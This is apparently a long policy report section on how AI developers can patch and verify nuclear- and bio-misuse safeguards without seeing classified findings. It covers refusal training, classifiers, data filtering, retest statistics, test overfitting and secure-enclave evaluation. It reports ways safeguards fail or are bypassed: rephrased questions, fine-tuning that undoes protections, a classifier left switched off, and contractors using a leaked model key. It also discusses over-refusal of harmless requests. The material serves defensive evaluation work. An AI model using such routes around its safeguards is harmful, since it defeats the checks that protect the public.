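Companies may find future orders easier to anticipate, even if the public does not. In August 2026 the White House planned to show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Those companies would know the standard before the government applied it, as power plant managers do.

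An order to block topic T would also reveal T, and to more people than a summary would, because users could work it out from the refusals. Blocking T's whole category would hide T but would also block legitimate questions. Orders are therefore better suited to measures that name no subject, such as checking customers' identities or keeping conversation records for longer. Anthropic had already adopted one such measure for Fable 5, requiring that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

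## Fixing a model without knowing exactly what was found

Whether a developer learns of a nuclear problem from a summary, a cleared employee, a list of risk indicators, or an order, its engineers usually have to fix the model without knowing exactly what the testers saw. This is called blind patching. The fix can be too narrow, leaving the model dangerous, or so broad that the model refuses questions from students, reactor engineers, and physicians who work with radioactive medicines.

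### How much detail each fix needs

Developers have four main mitigations, and some need a much more precise finding than others.

| Mitigation | What a precise fix requires | What a developer can do knowing only the category | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Example requests on the dangerous topic, or the kind of conversation in which refusals failed | Train the model to refuse the whole category | After an update to the model |
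| Classifier | A list of warning signs and some labeled examples | Flag the whole category | As soon as it is running |
| Filtering of training data | A description of the documents to remove | Remove documents about the whole category | Only in models trained afterwards |
| Access limits | How serious the problem is | Reserve the category for vetted users | Almost at once |

In refusal training, engineers show the model many requests along with the responses it should give. The model learns to treat similar requests the same way, so a developer who doesn't know the topic of the finding may train on the wrong examples. But a developer can make refusals harder to bypass in general without knowing anything about the finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates against hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts in each test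 came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the model had learned to resist more than the attacks it had already seen. The tests did not cover nuclear topics.

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. OpenAI graded GPT-4.5's long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat. Before safety measures, the model scored as high as 59% on one stage. Afterwards it scored 0% on all five, because it refused to answer. Yet on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, it scored 83% before the measures and 85% after. So if an engineer trains the model to refuse the wrong questions about a topic, people can still get the answers by asking differently.

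Access limits need the least detail, since a company can decide who may use a model without knowing which question it answered. They can also reduce the number of users a broad fix affects. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A developer told only that category C is dangerous could restrict it for flagged users and leave it open to everyone else. However, this would not stop a careful user who has never been flagged.

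### Too narrow or too broad

In the earlier example, the model gives dangerous help with topic T, one of 20 topics in category C. Suppose users hold 500 legitimate conversations a month about each topic. A developer who knows that T is the problem can block that topic alone and turn away 500 legitimate conversations a month, while one who knows only the category must block all 20 topics and turn away 10,000 to get the same protection.

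Guessing doesn't help. If the developer blocks five topics at random, it turns away 2,500 legitimate conversations and has a 25% chance of blocking T. Each further topic adds five percentage points to that chance and turns away another 500 conversations. A hint from NNSA that ruled out half of the category would still leave ten candidates, but the developer could then be certain of blocking T while turning away half as many legitimate conversations.

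Models refuse too many harmless requests even when their developers know what they want to block. OpenAI tested whether its models would answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. GPT-4.5 answered 85% of them. When harmless requests combined text with images, it answered only 31%, while an older model, o1, answered 96%. On the harmful requests in the same test, GPT-4.5 responded safely 99% of the time and o1 96%. Compared with o1, GPT-4.5's extra caution therefore raised the rate of safe responses by three percentage points and lowered the rate of answers to harmless requests by 65.

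Better training can reduce both errors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. But to train and grade a model this way, someone at the company has to be able to tell harmful requests about topic T from harmless requests on related topics.

A company is also more likely to hear about a fix that is too broad than one that is too narrow, because a physician who can't get an answer about a radioactive tracer may complain, while someone who gets dangerous help won't. A company that made a broad fix will therefore keep hearing reasons to narrow it, and without knowing what was found, it can't tell when it has narrowed the fix too far.

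### The arithmetic of withheld topics

A list of risk indicators can be incomplete because the agency has withheld some topics as too sensitive to name. Suppose NNSA leaves out a share *h* of the topics that concern it. A classifier built from the list detects a share *L* of the concerning conversations about listed topics and a share *U* of those about unlisted ones. If every topic comes up equally often, then:

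true detection rate = (1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *U*

Anthropic's classifier detected 94.8% of concerning prompts in its published test, so let *L* be 94.8%. The other two inputs are purely illustrative, because it is not public whether NNSA withheld any topics from Anthropic or how well the classifier would detect them. If *h* is 20% and *U* is 50%, the true rate is:

0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 86%

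The developer would still see 94.8%, because it can only write tests for topics it knows about. It would think it was missing about one concerning conversation in 19, when it was really missing one in seven.

About 70% of the missed conversations in this example concern unlisted topics. The engineers can see only the errors on listed topics, and even if they fixed all of them, the true rate would rise only to 90%.

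The apparent and true detection rates differ by *h* × (*L* − *U*), so the gap depends on how much the agency withholds and how well the classifier performs on topics it was not built for. The table gives the true rate for several combinations of *h* and *U*, with *L* fixed at 94.8%.

| Share of topics withheld | Classifier detects 80% on unlisted topics | Detects 50% | Detects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
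| 10% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| 20% | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| 40% | 89% | 77% | 65% |

A classifier that generalizes well loses little even if the agency withholds a lot. One that detects 80% of conversations on unlisted topics still does better overall with 40% of topics missing than a poor generalizer does with 10% missing. This is encouraging because developers can work on generalization without learning any secrets. One team could hide a fifth of the listed topics from the engineers who build the classifier, then test it on those topics. If it detected 60% of the conversations about them, 60% would be a reasonable first estimate of *U*.

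This estimate would probably be too high. The team would pick its hidden topics at random, while NNSA would withhold the most sensitive ones, which may have less in common with the listed topics. The formula also counts every conversation equally. If the withheld topics are the most dangerous, missing half of the conversations about them matters more than the overall rate reflects.

### What a developer can test alone

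OpenAI's nuclear tests in early 2025 show how much a company can learn without classified information. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the 222 general questions and the 87 for experts. According to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, the questions cannot be found online, so a model could not have memorized the answers from a published copy.

OpenAI's deep research system, which can browse the web, scored highest, answering 77% of the general questions and 74% of the expert ones correctly. By comparing such scores, a developer can see whether a new model knows more than the last one, or whether a filter has removed knowledge that the old model had.

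These tests are less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A model that scores 74% might have missed exactly the questions that matter for building a weapon, or only unimportant ones. The tests also depend on what their author knew and chose to ask. If people with classified experience know that topic T is the real obstacle, but no question covers it, the score doesn't measure the model's knowledge of it. Experts without clearances can add questions, but they can't check their set against the classified one.

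OpenAI warned about its lack of classified information in its system card for o1, and later in those for deep research and GPT-4.5. In the 2025 cards, it added that nuclear material and the equipment to make it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. These obstacles remain whatever a model knows, so they are better support than the test scores for OpenAI's conclusion that these models offered no meaningful help with a weapon.

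In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made nuclear and radiological risks a research category, meaning one the company is still learning to assess. Biological and chemical risks became a tracked category, which the company measures at every major release. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria. One is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm, which is difficult when the best tests are secret.

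The framework also anticipates that OpenAI may have to fix a model without knowing exactly what was found. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling." The framework does not explain what OpenAI would do if the government could not tell it which safeguards to strengthen.

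OpenAI's position was much the same in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context." The company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and the middle level of its scale for weapons risks mentions only those two. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI lists classified intelligence and expertise in defending against such weapons among the things no private company can replicate.

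OpenAI's 2026 model cards reflect the new categories. The introduction to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for the ability to improve AI itself, but gives no nuclear rating. OpenAI may still test for nuclear knowledge, but its headline ratings no longer include the result. The categories may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

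### Filtering weapons information out of training data

Refusals and classifiers block access to knowledge that a model still has. A developer can instead remove dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. This suits blind patching because the developer needs only a description of the subject and doesn't have to know which question the model answered or whether the answer was right.

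Companies already do some of this. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI removed a narrow set of documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that had little or no legitimate use. It also filtered the training data of an open-weight model, especially for hazardous biology, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Developers rarely publish details of their filtering. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies fear helping competitors and inviting copyright claims. Two experiments published in August 2025 give a better idea of what filtering can achieve.

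In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of spotting documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labeled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. They then scored the real training data with a small trained classifier and removed the documents that scored above a cut-off. They trained new models from scratch on the remaining data and compared them with matching models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

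The unfiltered model got 33.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects right, and the filtered one got 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, computer code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. These results are encouraging, but the absolute change was under three percentage points, in a model that knew little about the subject to begin with. The questions came from a public benchmark covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The filter also removed nuclear documents, but the experiment did not measure whether this reduced the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

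In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the classifier that did best on the invented documents was a large model following written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real documents, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one with no filtering. They suspect the invented documents did not resemble the real ones closely enough. A developer without access to a nuclear finding also has to rely on invented examples, as Anthropic did for its nuclear classifier, so its fix could fail in the same way.

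The other experiment removed far more knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied biology, using several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a list of biological terms. If it found fewer than two, it kept the document. Over 90% of documents passed at this stage.
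2. A small classifier read the rest and judged whether they really contained the unwanted kind of knowledge. It had learned from nearly 200,000 labeled examples.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8% of the main training data, but the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Running both stages took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

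Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the public biology benchmark, so a model could look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested their models in a format that never showed the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

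The effect also lasted. Further training meant to undo earlier safeguards on open-weight models usually succeeded within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of such training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on harmless text, which quickly undid another defense the researchers tested.

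When a passage in the conversation contained the missing information, filtered models could use it much as unfiltered ones did. A second defense, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combination of attacks. They also tried to teach models wrong answers by training them on false biology. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. Developers who try to teach a model wrong answers about nuclear weapons should expect similar trouble.

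The weakness matters less if a user would have to supply real secrets, since few people have any. It matters more if the danger comes from combining public documents, because a model with web search could look up what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could have searched for those documents too, so the model may add little. A capable model could still save the user a lot of time by finding the right documents and working out how they fit together.

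A nuclear version would face further difficulties. The biology researchers built their word list starting from more than 24,000 documents that others had already collected on the subject. A developer could similarly gather public nuclear texts, but the rule against singling out publications that contain secrets would make it hard for NNSA to help. The developer would have to filter broadly, and reactors and weapons rely on much of the same physics. Neither experiment measured how such a filter would affect a model's usefulness to reactor engineers.

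Filtering training data can protect only the next model, so a developer that received a finding today would also need refusals, a classifier or access limits for its current one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later project with the company AE Studio that aimed to reduce the drawbacks of broad removal. The model has separate compartments for different kinds of sensitive knowledge. During training, text about one of these subjects updates only that subject's compartment. The developer can later delete the compartment or leave it in place for trusted users. With four compartments, including one for nuclear physics, a single training run produces a model that the developer can set up in 16 ways (2⁴).

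Deleting a compartment worked about as well as filtering the data at every model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did not make the model worse at other things. A developer told only that its model has a nuclear problem could remove nuclear physics from the public version the same day and keep it in a version for vetted reactor engineers, without training another model.

But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

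### Fixes made from detailed findings

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests in which government experts could tell the developer what they had found. The experts, from CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), were testing security and safeguards against misuse. Neither account mentions classified nuclear information.

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By contrast, a company without cleared staff might wait half a year before anyone there could read a classified nuclear finding.

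UK AISI's work on biological safeguards took longer. From May to August, its testers repeatedly probed a prototype, which OpenAI strengthened between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI supplied more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to retrain parts of its classifiers. OpenAI could not have told from a score which of these responses a problem needed. UK AISI believed the safeguards as a whole became substantially stronger.

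Detailed findings also let developers fix more than the fault testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a finding that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of correcting a single weakness. Its engineers could see that the weakness belonged to a larger class. With only a "fail," they could not have recognized the class, and a fix that passed the next test might have left the other weaknesses in place.

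These accounts are limited as evidence because both companies had an interest in showing that cooperation works, and neither published failure rates from before and after the fixes. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also credits the work with concrete security improvements, but it was a party to the project. The fixes were fast partly because a flaw in ordinary software is often easier to correct than a model's behavior. Still, it is hard to dispute that engineers who can see a failure can work on its cause. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reports that CAISI has since taken on more of this testing.

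Much of the detail in these reports was about how the safeguards behaved rather than the dangerous subject they protected. NNSA could share more about safeguard behavior than about weapons.

The companies also shared a lot of information with the testers. Anthropic gave them descriptions of its safeguards, its detailed content rules, unprotected versions of its models, and the scores its classifiers produced during testing. Classification does not stop a developer from telling NNSA this much, and doing so could make blind patching more precise. Suppose the developer prepares four possible fixes: training on long conversations, refusing all of category C, a more sensitive classifier, and limiting the category to vetted users. Cleared experts who had seen the problem with topic T could reply "the first one." A reviewer would have to approve that reply, but it carries no more information than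 two yes-or-no answers, and the developer would not have to block 20 topics to stop one.

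## Checking that a fix worked

Checking whether a developer's fix worked requires answering four questions, and neither the government nor the developer can answer all of them alone.

| Question | What NNSA can find out | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fix stop the original finding? | The answer, by repeating the classified test | Nothing directly, unless a cleared employee reads the results |
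| Does it stop variants of the finding? | Part of the answer, from new attacks by its experts | Part of the answer, from harmless practice topics and its own unclassified questions |
| Does it run on all traffic? | Nothing, without access to the company's systems | The answer, if it knows every route by which people reach the model |
| Will it survive the next model? | Nothing until that model exists | Nothing until that model exists |

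A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. After a fix, the model might refuse in all ten of the original conversations about topic T but still help someone who asks in French. A classifier might recognize the request in both languages but never run on conversations from a tenth of users.

The one documented nuclear fix is Anthropic's classifier, for which NNSA checked the labels on invented prompts. Anthropic has kept working with the agency to test its models, but has not said whether NNSA repeated its classified test with the classifier running. Such a retest would have to cover the whole product, including the refusals, classifiers and account checks that real users face. NNSA would also have to decide what counts as success. If a classifier only flags conversations for later review, the model's answers will be as dangerous as before, so testers would have to count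 the flags rather than judge the answers.

### What a clean retest can show

In the earlier example, the model gave dangerous help in six of ten conversations about topic T. Suppose NNSA repeats the ten conversations after the fix and the model refuses every time. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of that result would be about one in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰), so the fix clearly helped. But a model that still gave dangerous help a quarter of the time would have a 6% chance of refusing all ten times (0.75¹⁰), so NNSA would need far more than ten conversations to show that the problem is gone.

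A retest with no failures, like the classifier's perfect score on about 80 benign prompts, only sets an upper limit on the failure rate *p*. For *n* independent probes, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5% gives a limit of roughly 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100 probes produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

That sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. At a 3% failure rate, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 78%:

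1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The fix described earlier, which raised refusals in long conversations from 71% to 96% on harmless practice topics, would do slightly worse. Its 4% failure rate would give the same attacker an 87% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.1%, and confirming that rate would take about 3,000 probes without a failure. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each conversation, that is 750 hours of work on a single topic.

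All of these figures assume that the probes are independent. If NNSA's 100 probes were really five questions, each reworded 20 times, and rewordings of the same question tended to succeed or fail together, the test would provide little more evidence than five probes. Five clean probes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. To interpret a pass, the developer would need to know how many different questions NNSA used, which NNSA could probably disclose without revealing any of them.

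An average failure rate can also hide how a model fails. A rate of 3% might mean that every phrasing gets past the fix three times in 100, or that three phrasings in 100 get past it every time. The second case is worse, because anyone who found one of those phrasings could reuse it and pass it on. Testers have to try each phrasing several times to tell the two cases apart.

The developer could partly make up for NNSA's small sample by running thousands of long conversations about its practice topics overnight. A program can usually recognize a refusal, so no weapons expert has to judge the answers. This would measure the general weakness precisely, but it could not show whether something peculiar to topic T gets around the refusals, so NNSA's smaller test would still be necessary.

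### How a secret test wears out

If the model fails the retest, the company will change something and ask for another test. After several rounds, the company may have fitted its model to the test's particular questions without having seen any of them, because it kept the changes that happened to help on those questions and dropped the rest.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants can repeatedly submit predictions and see how they score against hidden answers. It demonstrates the problem with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses at 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that got more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. The combined entry scores better as the attacker tries more sets, but it does no better than chance on 8,000 other answers.

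The reasoning in their proof can be adapted to a pass-or-fail retest:

1. Take a model that the company chose without any feedback from the test, and *n* questions drawn at random. The chance that its failure rate on those questions differs from its true failure rate by more than a margin *ε* is at most 2*e*^(−2*ε*²*n*). This is a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
2. After *k* answers of "pass" or "fail," the company could have arrived at any of up to 2ᵏ models, one for each possible sequence of answers.
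3. The test has to be reliable for whichever of these models the company submits, so the chances of error add up to at most 2ᵏ × 2*e*^(−2*ε*²*n*).
4. Setting this equal to *d*, the accepted chance of error, and solving for the margin gives:

*ε* = √[(*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)]

The table gives the margin for an accepted error of 5%.

| Earlier answers from the same test | Margin with 200 questions | Margin with 1,000 questions |
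|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 13.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 16.3 points | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 20.9 points | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 31.0 points | 13.8 points |

With 200 questions, ten earlier answers widen the margin from about 10 points to 16. A model that failed 5% of the questions might then have a true failure rate as high as 21%. NNSA would need about 576 questions to bring the margin back to about 10 points.

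A perfect score is more informative, but it too shows less as the test is reused. By similar reasoning, a model that passes all 200 questions on a fresh test has a true failure rate below about 1.5%. If the developer has already received ten answers from that test, the same score only shows that the rate is below about 5%.

These are worst cases, and competitors who are simply trying to do well seem to cause much less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle and found little overfitting, with scores generally within the range that chance would explain. A company that makes a few sensible repairs probably resembles these contestants. A company that automatically trained hundreds of versions of a model and submitted each until one passed would be closer to the worst case.

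Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With ordinary scoring, the worst possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, but with the Ladder it grows extremely slowly, no faster than the cube root of that number's logarithm. NNSA could do something similar by replying "no clear improvement" until a fix is substantially better than the last. This would also reveal less of what the experts know, but engineers who had made a small but real improvement would not find out.

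The protection weakens if a contestant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. NNSA would therefore have to keep a single count of its answers about all of a company's models, including answers it gives to other companies that share results with it.

The simplest protection is to keep some questions in reserve. Kaggle uses one part of its hidden data for scores during a contest and another for the final ranking. NNSA could likewise use one set of questions while the company works on a fix and a fresh set for the final decision. But cleared experts would have to spend time writing each fresh set and making it as difficult as the last.

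### Whether the safeguard is switched on

Even an excellent classifier offers no protection in conversations it isn't run on. Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap involved biological weapons, but a nuclear safeguard could fail in the same way.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous biology requests did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges were never reviewed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often loosely, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably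 have got a job with one of these vendors.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, unless the model missed many dangerous transcripts. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. But it also concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models pose from "very low" in February to "low."

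At any time in those eleven months, Anthropic could have checked the classifier's labels on thousands of test prompts and found nothing wrong, because the classifier itself was working. A government retest through an ordinary customer account would also have missed the gap.

A developer can look for such gaps by planting test conversations that contain a harmless phrase the classifier should always flag. It could send these through every route to the model, including the website, the programming interface, business customers' systems and contractors' tools. But this only tests the routes that someone thinks of. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it would probably not have tested them.

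The developer can check coverage without relying on anyone's list by comparing the number of exchanges its models process with the number the classifier examines. The gap at Anthropic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, which should have been noticeable. The count of processed exchanges has to come from a record that the faulty setting cannot switch off, such as the computing time used. If a classifier checks only a sample by design, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier did when it was announced, the developer can compare the share of exchanges it examines with the intended share.

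None of this requires knowledge of weapons, so a developer can do it without NNSA. An independent assessor could verify the counts if the company allowed it, and NNSA could ask for the same counts before accepting a fix as complete.

Coverage can also fail when someone gets around it. The Next Web reported that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. For about two weeks, they could have used that model without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes.

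### When the model changes

A retest applies to one version of a model, and developers replace models quickly. If a company released a new model every two months and NNSA took three months to retest each one, every result would arrive after the next model was in use.

Some fixes carry over to a new model better than others. A developer has to filter the training data and repeat refusal training for each model, and refusal training may give a different result even with the same examples. A classifier that screens users' questions can stay in place, since the questions don't depend on the model. But a more capable model may give useful help on topics where its predecessor was harmless, and a classifier built around the old findings may not cover those topics.

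Safeguards also change while a model is in use. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. It asked a range of experts about the new boundary and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful requests. A company could adjust a nuclear classifier in a similar way, but it would not notice if the new boundary let topic T through.

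A pass from NNSA should name the exact versions of the model and safeguards it covers. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, and repeated use would make the secret questions less useful. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to run its own unclassified tests on every version. NNSA could then repeat the classified test when those results change noticeably, when a new model is much more capable, or when the developer loosens a safeguard it built in response to a finding.

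### Testing inside a secure enclave

If NNSA retests a model on the company's computers, the company could read NNSA's questions. If the company gives NNSA a copy of the model, the company has to trust the government with its most valuable property. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, offers a way to test the model without either side seeing what the other contributed.

Google, the nonprofit OpenMined and several partners tried this in 2026, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure. In outline, it works like this:

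1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that allow anyone to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so even the cloud company cannot read it.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from the software, which changes if anyone alters the software at all.
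4. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to. If they match, the tester sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Both parties may also want to keep some of their software secret, which makes it hard for the other side to check that it won't secretly send data out. OpenMined's solution is to let each party redact parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything out of the enclave.

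*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that used stand-ins for the real secrets. Staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part in testing GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving what the enclave would do.

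The 2026 trials used real confidential data. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The questions covered several hazards, including nuclear and radiological ones, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the model's parameters, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

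If everything works, an enclave proves that the agreed software ran on the tester's questions and the developer's model, and that neither side saw the other's material. The tester and developer still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude against them. In the Google trials, the testers had to trust Google even more, because it owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also verified the chip's signature. Some of Google's software was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. NNSA would probably want a cloud company with no stake in the result, and someone other than the developer to verify the signature.

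Enclaves can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack, including ones that infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing. Its proposed system includes the enclave's basic software in the fingerprint, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses.

Model size is another obstacle. The Google trial ran a small model on a single chip, but the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues regard enclaves that span many machines as the next step. Until such enclaves exist, the method will not work for the models that NNSA most needs to test.

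An enclave would solve only part of the problem for a nuclear retest. NNSA would still have to keep classified information on government-approved systems, so the enclave could not run on an ordinary commercial cloud. NNSA's experts would also have to decrypt and assess the answers themselves, as AVERI did in the trial with MLCommons' questions. Whatever they then told the developer would raise the same problems of secrecy and test reuse as any other retest.

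An enclave test also does not show what the company runs for its customers the next day. Developers could address this by running their public services in enclaves too, which would let outsiders check that the deployed software matched the tested version. WhatsApp already handles some AI requests in enclaves. The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system, and its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to include all critical data in the fingerprint and never to trust anything left out of it. Critical data would include a setting that turns off a classifier, like the one behind Anthropic's 133 million unchecked exchanges. If the fingerprint did not cover that setting, the software would pass the check whether the classifier was on or off.

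The government is interested in such methods. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, models or tests must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says the technique becomes particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those used by government bodies. NIST has also started a simpler program, which tests models on hidden datasets in an isolated environment. It began with image analysis, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

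### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem. They may need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, perhaps before a country dismantles it under a treaty, but the country will not let them learn its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge protocol is a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

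Their method passes neutrons through an object to make an image of it, somewhat like an X-ray, but arranges for the image of a genuine warhead to come out blank:

1. The host country provides a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and the object to be checked.
2. The host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If the reference would add 1,200 counts at one spot, the host loads 3,800 there in advance, to make a total of 5,000. Where the reference would add 2,000, the host loads 3,000.
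3. The inspector decides at random which loaded detectors to use on the reference and which on the other object.
4. If the two objects match, every spot on both images ends up near 5,000, apart from random variation of about 70 counts. The inspector sees a featureless image and learns nothing about the design. If the host has replaced some of the material in the second object, some spots will be clearly too high or too low.

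A host with a fake warhead could prepare a detector to match it, but would not know where the inspector would use that detector. Each round therefore has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud. After five rounds, a fake has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected, which Glaser (2015) describes as 95% confidence.

The procedure proves that the objects match, but not that any of them is a warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that every object could be an identical empty container. The inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference is genuine, such as having seen the host remove it from a deployed missile, and they have to keep track of it from then on.

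A failed measurement is a risk for the host because an image that isn't blank reveals part of what the host loaded into the detector, and so part of the warhead's design. A slightly misaligned detector could show the outlines of a genuine warhead, and tiny errors could add up over many inspections. Glaser and colleagues later acknowledged in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that they had yet to demonstrate a practical system.

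NNSA could choose what to test late in the process, borrowing from the inspector's late choice in neutron imaging, which Marleau and colleagues considered one of the most important parts of the idea. A developer would first declare which model and safeguards it was running everywhere. NNSA would then choose, without warning, which accounts, routes and times to check with a harmless test phrase. If a safeguard were missing from one route in ten, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding the gap. The developer would have to give NNSA a complete list of routes, which Anthropic found was not easy to compile.

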